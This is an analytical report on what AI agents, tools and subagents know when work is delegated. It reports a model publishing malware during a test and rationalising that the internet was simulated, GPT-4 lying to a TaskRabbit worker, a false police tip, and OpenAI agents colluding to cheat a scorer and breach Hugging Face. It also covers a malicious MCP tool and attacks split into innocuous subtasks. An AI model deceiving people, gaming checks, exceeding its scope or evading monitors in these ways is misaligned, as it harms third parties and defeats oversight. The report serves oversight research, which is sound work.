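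The orchestrator could not have learned the 2% harm rate from reports alone. Harm appears in 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% of reports, but the figure would be the same if the delegate did harm in 6% of tasks and the check caught a tenth of it, or if the delegate did harm in 0.6% of tasks and the check caught all of it. After fifty clean reports, the chance that at least one task had done harm would be about 94% in the first case and zero in the second. Someone has to examine a sample of tasks with a more reliable method than the check to tell these cases apart.

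The figures also change if failures are correlated. Suppose that 2% of delegates have a flaw that makes them do harm in every task, that the others never do harm, and that the same delegate handles all fifty tasks:

| Assumption | Chance of any harm beforehand | Chance after fifty clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and checks are independent | 64% | 51% |
| A flawed delegate does harm every time, and checks are independent | 2% | Less than one in a billion |
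| A flawed delegate does harm every time, and the check catches either all of its harms or none | 2% | 1.4% |

If the checks are independent, they would almost certainly have caught a flawed delegate, so the clean reports are very reassuring. If the check has a blind spot for a particular flaw, the first clean report lowers the risk to 1.4% and the other forty-nine give no further information. The expected number of harms is then about 0.7, the same as when everything is independent, but it comes from a small chance that all fifty tasks went wrong. An orchestrator that uses copies of one model to do the work and to check it may be closer to the second case, since the copies could share a blind spot.

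## What can tools, outside systems and people do without the model knowing?

An orchestrator at least knows what instructions it wrote for its subagents. It has much less information about what will happen when it calls a program that a stranger wrote, publishes a file that other people's computers will open, or asks a person for help.

### What a model sees when it calls a tool

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to other software. A developer offers tools by writing an MCP server, a program that may run on the user's own computer or on someone else's. The agent's application requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. The application puts this list into the model's context. To use a tool, the model writes a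 request with the inputs filled in. The server then runs its code and sends back a result. The application adds the result to the context, but not the server's code.

An email tool might have the description "Sends an email", take an address, a subject line and the text as inputs, and return "Email sent". If the code also does something else, the description, inputs and result don't have to show it.

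The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning a model can find and call them on its own initiative. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. This helps if the model is about to email the wrong customer, but it doesn't help much against a dishonest tool, because the person approving the call sees the same address and text that the model wrote, and no more of the tool's code than the model does.

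An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), warns that tools amount to "arbitrary code execution", so a tool can do whatever the computer allows its code to do. It tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour, including annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels for whether a tool changes data, whether its effects are reversible and whether it contacts the open internet. Dumbris (2026) writes in *MCP Tool Annotations* that agents usually don't receive them because adoption has been slow. Even accurate annotations would be too coarse to reveal many harms. For example, an email tool would have the same internet label whether it sent a message to one person or two.

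### The email tool that copied every message

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a tool called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' emails. The tool let AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, which had not made it. According to Postmark, someone impersonating the company published 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 then blind-copied every email to an outside server. Koi found that the only change was one added line of code. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

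It is unclear how many emails the tool copied. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails copied a day. The email company Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total, and a download doesn't mean anyone used the package. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Two days is a short time for a tool to become as trusted as Koi describes. Koi also sells protection against this kind of attack. These points don't affect the account of what the code did.

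Suppose an AI assistant used version 1.0.16 to send an invoice to a supplier, and its overseers then questioned it through a perfect reporter. If it had seen only the tool's description and the result, its honest answers would have been roughly these:

| Question | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| Did you send the invoice to the supplier? | "Yes" |
| Did you address it to anyone else? | "No" |
| Did anyone else receive a copy? | "Not as far as I know" |
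| Could the tool have sent a copy to someone else? | "Yes", as with any tool whose code the model has not read |
| Have you read the code of this version? | "No" |

The assistant could not have learned about the copying from experience with the tool. The result was the same whether or not the server sent a copy, so a thousand successful emails would have been no evidence that the tool was safe. The 15 good versions were little better as evidence, since version 1.0.16 ran different code under the same name. According to Model Context Protocol, a server can notify applications when its list of tools changes. Here the list would have stayed the same, because only the code behind the tool changed.

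The assistant might still have found out. If the package was on the user's computer and the assistant could read files there, it could have opened the code and seen the added line. If it had access to the email logs, it could have checked them for an unexpected recipient, as Koi recommends users do. But it would have needed a reason to look, and reading every tool's code after every update takes time. If the server runs on another company's computers, the assistant can't read the code at all. The last question in the table is useful for overseers because, if the answer is "no", the assistant's other answers rest on the tool's description of itself.

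A harmful tool can also act before any model calls it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package from June 2026 that impersonated an official MCP server for databases. Its code ran as soon as someone installed it and sent out details of the computer. A model asked to list its tool calls could have answered completely and honestly without mentioning what the package did.

These two entries show that malicious MCP packages exist, but they are little evidence of how common such packages are, because a database of this kind leaves out malicious packages that nobody has caught and doesn't count the honest ones. An assistant that knew only these cases would be like the orchestrator in the backup example that knows harm is possible but can't estimate how often it happens.

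### When orchestrators trust a label

Subagents also come with descriptions that may be wrong. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how much orchestrators rely on these descriptions. Each of its 1,890 tasks gives an orchestrator four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that work in the user's interest. In most tasks the orchestrator sees a label for each subagent, such as the name of its model or whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator. The experimenters can change these labels without changing the models behind them. They tested 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent).

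In one task, a user asked for more disk space, and the program installed for the job deleted every cache directory. The experimenters had swapped the subagents' family labels, so an outside model appeared to be from the orchestrator's own family. The orchestrator let that model run the program, while the subagent that really was from its family only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success. Across the benchmark, swapping the labels made orchestrators nearly three times as likely to obtain the risky subagent's response.

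When another subagent contradicted a subagent's risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 48% to 100% across systems. This average covers a small share of the runs. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, out of 27,826, in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. They used an AI model to score the runs, and it agreed well, but not perfectly, with human experts on this measure. When orchestrators had to consult all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

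Unlike the email assistant, an orchestrator that overrides a warning has the warning in its context. If overseers ask whether any subagent objected, a perfect reporter can tell them. But if they ask whether the program is safe to run, it may honestly answer "yes" because it believes the subagent with the more trusted label. Of the three defences Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

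### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

In the postmark-mcp case, agents ran harmful code that someone else had written. In an incident Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an AI model wrote harmful code and other organisations' systems ran it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could search, but a misconfiguration gave it access to the real internet. Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already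 run it. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The code sent the scanner's credentials to Claude, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. Anthropic found the incident during a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of an attack by its own agents, which the next section covers.

According to Anthropic, Claude "did not even know the company existed" when it uploaded the package, so it could not have named the victim in advance even if it had reported everything it knew. But Claude had written the code and knew what it would do to any computer that installed it. To see that the plan could harm strangers, it only had to know that the internet it had reached was real.

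Soon after choosing the plan, Claude noted that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it then decided that someone had staged the environment, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof. The certificates and the date were genuine. Claude never seriously reconsidered, and when automated scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

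### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic accepted Claude's stated reasoning that it had believed the registry was part of the simulation. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but did not settle how much the models knew. In September, Anthropic said in a fuller assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

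The assessment calls Claude's reasoning biased because Claude interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Claude had clearly judged the result to be a sign of a real system for about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation for 72%, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

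Some of this gap may have an innocent explanation. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation, which is a reason to be more sceptical of signs that the internet is real, and the copies did not have that context. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas Claude had to raise the question itself. The prompt alone does not explain how Claude's answers changed during the run, however. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether Claude's actions might affect real systems:

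| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged a possible real-world effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after Claude committed to the upload, around action 70 | About 88% |
| Up to around action 170 | About 60% |
| Around action 250 | About 15% |
| When Claude published the package, around action 1,400 | Close to zero |
| After the second time the software condensed Claude's context, around action 1,690 | About 40%, then about 30% |

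Claude was therefore most willing to acknowledge the danger just after choosing the plan, and least willing around the time it carried the plan out. If overseers had asked only at publication, Claude would almost always have told them that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic also reran Claude from just before it committed to the upload, with altered evidence. When there were stronger signs that the internet was real, Claude said it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When Anthropic added a line explicitly saying that the server was on the public internet, Claude never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Claude 90% of the time when it came immediately before the action, but only 40%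 of the time when Claude had read it three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that Claude carried on partly because it had already started.

How much ELK would have helped depends on whether Claude believed its own statements. If Claude believed it was in a simulation, an honest reporter would have repeated that false belief. If Claude had doubts that it did not write down, a reporter that could read them might have warned the overseers. There is weak evidence of such doubts. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into written explanations to examine 234 actions in which Claude referred to the environment as simulated. In 44 of them, the explanation indicated that the environment was real, although Claude's text at that point expressed no such doubt. The tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive.

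Claude's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When Claude admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. In one exchange it lowered its estimate from 5% to 2% or less, and called the 5% "a lazy hedge". Asking a model what it knows is evidently not a fully reliable way to find out.

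Claude's reasoning could also mislead an automated overseer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

### When a person does the work

When a model delegates a task to a person, the model may know more than the person does. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. During the tests, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker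 that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The worker unknowingly helped an AI system get past a barrier meant to block AI systems. GPT-4 knew this, and its written reasoning showed that it was deceiving the worker. Overseers could have learned everything they needed by asking it, through a perfect reporter, whether it had told the worker the truth.

In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, newer models also tried to act through people, coaching them to disclose confidential information. Lynch and colleagues were deliberately searching for such failures, so their results don't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

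Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, includes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It did so on 18 July, during an automated test that told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about the murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer.

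Claude had enough information to know that the tip was false, since it had made up the sighting. An officer reading the tip would not have known this and might have spent time looking for the witness or the supposed suspect. Claude may have treated the form as a practice exercise and never considered that someone would read it, so it may not have known about that risk. Overseers could still have caught the problem by asking whether the statement was true.

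The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks after Claude submitted it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic says that the cases it found in this review had minimal real-world impact. In July, Claude could not have known how the police would handle the tip, because that depended on their own procedures, which the form did not show.

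People can also act without the model knowing. If an agent hires a courier to deliver confidential papers, the courier could photograph them on the way and still truthfully report that they had arrived. The agent would not know about the photographs, just as the email assistant did not know about the blind copies. Overseers would have to question the courier or otherwise check how the papers were handled, much as they would have to inspect a tool's code. Permissions and records of where code came from can also limit or reveal such harm, as discussed later under overseeing the whole chain.

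## What did the agents know in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Agents assigned work to one another and often passed on parts of the work they received. They wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could look up what many of them knew.

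Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

A month earlier, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, had asked whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether there was "value drift" between it and its subagents (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The answer matters for oversight because overseers could have failed to learn of the harm in two ways. The agents they questioned may not have known of it, so even perfect honesty would not have revealed it. Or agents may have known, but nobody asked them.

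### Why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task required an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

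All the agents could install software from the same internal store. Some of those with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents there and began using the store as a message board. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. On the board, they then worked mostly on ways to fool the scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would show how the scorer worked.

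The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so they could have passed days earlier, and breaking into Hugging Face could not improve their results. If someone had asked them whether they needed the information, many would have sincerely but wrongly said yes.

### How one agent came to hand out hundreds of assignments

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. On 8 July it posted a request for help with its impossible task. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent a file of its findings, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". This report calls the newcomer the successor because OpenAI redacted part of its name.

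The successor had less control over its delegates than an ordinary orchestrator has over its subagents. It had not started them and could not choose their models or tools. It could only post assignments addressed to particular agents, which had their own tasks and were free to ignore it. It still decided it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These percentages are uncertain because they combine two methods of counting assignments.

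The recipients often delegated in turn. For example, the successor put a series of agents in charge of finding out exactly how the scorer ran. It told them to find agents with little budget left and recruit them for experiments that might make the recruits fail their own tasks. About half a dozen agents helped one recruit prepare its experiment, which revealed part of the command that started the scorer. A recruit like this could be working on the successor's project while dealing mainly with a recruiter.

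Some recruiters were pushy. An agent called KAM1196A reasoned that "We should obey collective" and promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make the agent fail. It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the results would help hundreds of agents and asked KAM1196A to keep its promise. KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

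Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents to see how far the successor's assignments had spread. Nine of the agents had at some point received an assignment that originated with the successor, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The count includes assignments of every kind, and most of the successor's concerned the scorer, so it does not mean that the successor directed 30% of the attack.

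### What the coordinators knew

The successor knew that the work it was assigning was meant to make cheating look legitimate and to erase the evidence that it had already seen a flag it should not have. An honest answer about those assignments would have exposed both aims.

The attack on Hugging Face seems to have begun with the founder. On the morning of 9 July, it noticed a dataset there that the owner had restricted, considered asking whether any agent had login credentials, and posted about it on the board. The next day, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that had leaked online and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join.

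On 9 July the founder could not have known that its post would lead to a break-in, because that depended on discoveries other agents had not yet made. If overseers had asked it that morning whether anyone was going to attack Hugging Face, it could have honestly said that it knew of no such plan. But it did know that it was looking for a way into restricted data, and asking about that would have given the overseers a reason to step in.

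By the afternoon of 11 July, the coordinators knew far more. An agent called JAN183411 had run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it became one of the main organisers. It and another agent, LILY, assigned other agents to separate parts of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a message in which JAN183411 asks the "swarm" to hold off while it prepares to copy data out. JAN183411 was causing some of the harm itself, so it did not need a report from another agent to know about it.

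The successor was not a main organiser of the attack, but it knew about the attack and tried to use it. It asked agents to search Hugging Face's network for a connection to the programs they had been assigned to hack in the test. It acknowledged that the two were probably separate and asked the agents to report back even if they found nothing. They found no connection. The successor then seems to have lost interest, though its run may simply have ended.

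The agents directing the attack knew about the hacking. No single agent was at the top, although Schulman's question assumed one was. OpenAI found that the agents' goals drifted somewhat as they took on one another's, and one agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. The coordinators still knew what was happening because they were pursuing the same goals.

### What the participants said about the attack

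Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons for joining:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
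| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or agents were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent had to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

An AI model sorted the agents' reasons for joining, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. If the figures are roughly right, three-quarters of these agents joined without citing an assignment. Tracing assignments from one agent to the next would therefore have missed many participants in the attack, who decided to help after reading about it on the board.

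Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One observed that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its intended task. By contrast, Claude Mythos 5 had mostly described the real internet as a simulation when it published its malicious package. The finding about the Hugging Face agents comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts. These are good evidence that agents commonly knew the attack was outside their task, but they don't show how many of the 700 attackers knew it.

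The agents rarely stopped when they had doubts, but the investigators describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers and decided not to, but kept using the stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and first asked the other agents for their consent. It dropped the idea after one of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The name of the agent that objected matches that of 38148c, which had found the credentials and the way in.

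These examples suggest that the agents tended to look to one another for permission. OpenAI describes one that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It paused, and another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Training may partly explain this. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and believes that some of them generalised from this to unofficial channels. Agents with that training may have treated a stranger's assignment on the board as a genuine instruction.

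None of the agents told a human what they knew. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting the exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Neither looked for a way to report what it had seen. OpenAI could not rely on the agents to volunteer this information, so someone had to ask them or read what they were writing.

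### What OpenAI's staff noticed

Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks before the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. |
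| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the software store. They took it offline and then rebuilt it, which also erased the board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| 17 July | Having read Hugging Face's announcement that an unknown attacker had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
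| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and then to evidence that its own agents were the attackers. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly. |

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem in early July. The agents had a new board within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the earlier board or how much the agents' communication mattered, even though responders had identified a board on 27 June. Information was lost between people here, as it can be between a subagent and its orchestrator.

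OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read its agents' written reasoning during training and tests. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is evidence that the agents' reasoning contained warning signs and that nobody was reading it. It is weaker evidence that such a monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI refined its methods after learning what this one looked like.

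### How far to trust the evidence

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreed scope did not include how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the table of what staff noticed relies on OpenAI's own account.

The investigators also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. They had to judge what the agents knew from what the agents wrote at the time. An agent may have known the limits of its task without mentioning them, so the written record probably understates how many agents knew they were doing something wrong.

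The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, but they were far too long for three people to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that these analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. Some of the underlying records were also unreliable.

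OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the other examples are paraphrases. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

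In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, which would help show what they knew. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions made it clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw, but outsiders can't read the exact wording.

### Was the knowledge absent or unasked?

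The evidence suggests that the agents knew about the attack itself, but nobody asked them about it. From the morning of 11 July, hundreds of agents knew that they were breaking into Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already active on the board by then, more than 90% joined quickly. Almost any of them could have revealed the attack by honestly answering "Are you doing anything outside your assigned task?" The weaknesses in the investigation mostly affect the exact counts and do little to weaken this conclusion, because several agents described the attack in their own words and Hugging Face had separately found evidence of the break-in.

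On 9 July, overseers could have learned about the board, the cheating and the search for credentials, any of which would have been a good reason to stop the test. But no agent had yet worked out how to get into Hugging Face, which agents did two days later, so overseers could not have learned the method.

If the overseers had questioned only the successor, what they learned would have depended on when they asked and how they worded the question. On 9 July it was the best single agent to ask, because it was sending about a fifth of the assignments and had the founder's notes. On 11 July it could still have told them that agents were inside Hugging Face's network. But by then other agents were sending about 95% of the assignments, and the successor may not have known what JAN183411's helpers had copied. A question about its own assignments would have left out most of the attack, so the overseers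 would also have needed to ask what it knew about other agents.

Questioning one agent at random would probably have revealed nothing, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never used the board. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that used it made up 6%, and a random sample of 50 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). But six hours after the first message, only 76 agents had posted, and the same sample would have had about a 17% chance of including at least one of those. These figures are rough because OpenAI started the agents in batches and they ran for different lengths of time.

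OpenAI staff could also have read every message still stored on the board without questioning anyone, because the board was on the company's own server. They would have needed some help to follow the messages, which the agents wrote in a dense shorthand. Wijk and colleagues found that single messages were hard to understand without the reasoning of the agents that wrote and read them.

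## What if each agent knows only a harmless part?

Someone can split a harmful task into parts so small that no agent knows enough to reveal it, and an orchestrator can do the same by accident. Overseers could then question every agent and get only honest answers without learning of the harm. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, hundreds of agents each knew enough to reveal what was happening.

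### Individual, distributed and common knowledge

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, used it to analyse networks of computers, in which each machine can act only on what it started with and what it has observed since. They distinguish several ways in which a group can know a fact *φ*:

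- Someone knows *φ* (written *Sφ*) if at least one member has individual knowledge of it.
- Everyone knows *φ* (*Eφ*) if each member has individual knowledge of it.
- The group has distributed knowledge of *φ* (*Dφ*) if a person who knew everything the members know would know *φ*.
- The group has common knowledge of *φ* (*Cφ*) if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

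Common knowledge implies that everyone knows, which implies that someone knows, which implies distributed knowledge. The reverse implications can fail. Even perfect reporters on every model reveal only what at least one model knows. They can therefore all miss a harm that is distributed knowledge (*Dφ* is true) but that no single model knows about (*Sφ* is false), unless someone combines their answers.

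The formal definition uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Let *Wᵢ* be the set of worlds that agent *i* can't rule out. The agent knows *φ* if *φ* is true in every world in *Wᵢ*. The group has distributed knowledge of *φ* if *φ* is true in every world that no member can rule out, which is every world in the intersection *W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Wₙ*.

Suppose a scheduling agent knows that a pump will run tonight (*p*), and a maintenance agent knows that if the pump runs, the cellar will flood (*p* implies *q*).

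| Possible world | Can the scheduling agent rule it out? | Can the maintenance agent rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The pump runs and the cellar floods | No | No |
| The pump runs and the cellar stays dry | No | Yes |
| The pump is off and the cellar floods | Yes | No |
| The pump is off and the cellar stays dry | Yes | No |

Neither agent knows that the cellar will flood, because each thinks it might stay dry. Only the world in the top row, where the cellar floods, is possible in both columns, so the two agents have distributed knowledge of the flood.

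Common knowledge is much harder to reach. Halpern and Moses illustrate it with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice can't tell whether she is muddy herself, and if she were clean, Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows. Their father can make the fact common knowledge by announcing it to all the children together, but not by telling each child in private. Halpern and Moses prove that agents need common knowledge to act at exactly the same moment, and that they can't attain it if messages may get lost. Delegated harm doesn't require such coordination, because subagents can cause it together without knowing about each other. Preventing it doesn't require common knowledge either, as long as one party knows about the harm and can stop the work.

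### Three harmless bookings at a hospital

Suppose an orchestrator gives three subagents one job each at a hospital. The first books the backup generator's yearly service for Saturday, which takes the generator offline all day. The second hires an electrician to replace a switchboard the same day, which cuts the mains supply. The third schedules a full list of operations for Saturday. Each job is routine, but together they leave the hospital without power while patients are in surgery.

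Each of the three facts could be true or false, so there are eight possible worlds. Each subagent knows one fact, so it can narrow these to four, and only one of the four is the disaster. Any two subagents that pool what they know can narrow them to two, and only all three together can be certain of the disaster.

Asking for probabilities, which worked well for the fifty clean reports, does not help much here. Suppose the generator is out of service one day in fifty, the mains supply is off one day in fifty, and the hospital operates on half of all days, all independently. The generator subagent would estimate the danger at 1/50 × 1/2 = 1%. The mains subagent would also estimate 1%, and the theatre subagent 1/50 × 1/50 = 0.04%. Each estimate is correct given what that subagent knows, but any average of them is far too low. It is more useful to ask what would make the job dangerous. The generator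 subagent could answer "a power cut during the service", which the overseers can then check for.

What the orchestrator can reveal depends on whether it knows the purpose of the jobs:

| Question | Any one subagent | Orchestrator told to cause a blackout | Orchestrator told only to book the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are you arranging for Saturday? | Its own job | All three jobs | All three jobs |
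| Is anyone trying to harm patients? | "Not as far as I know" | "Yes" | "Not as far as I know" |
| Will the theatres lose power during an operation? | "Probably not" | "Yes" | "Yes" if it has compared the dates, otherwise perhaps "no" |

If the orchestrator knows the purpose, the overseers can learn of the plan by questioning it, even if the subagents know very little. If the orchestrator doesn't know the purpose, the overseers depend on it to notice the clash. Under Halpern and Moses's main definition, it knows about the clash once all three dates are in its context, because the power is off in every world that fits the context. But they point out that, under this definition, a machine can know things it may never have computed. The model could therefore have all three dates in its context without having drawn the conclusion, and the overseers would have nothing to elicit. As with the deleted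 backup, a direct question might prompt the model to work it out, but only if the overseers thought to ask.

The orchestrator may not have the dates, because a report such as "generator service booked" leaves them out. If a user gave the three jobs to three separate orchestrators, only the user would know about all three. At the other extreme, Halpern and Moses note that if all the machines base their knowledge on one shared memory, any distributed knowledge in the group is also common knowledge. The message board in the Hugging Face attack moved its agents closer to sharing one memory.

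Harmless facts can cause harm when they are combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies AI agents that each truthfully share information they treat as harmless, such as a location, a role or what an ID number refers to. No single agent has enough information to identify the person concerned, but an adversarial agent can do so by questioning several of them and combining their answers.

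### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

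The attackers built a framework in which Claude split each attack into small technical tasks for Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work and, at its peak, made several requests a second. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the case.

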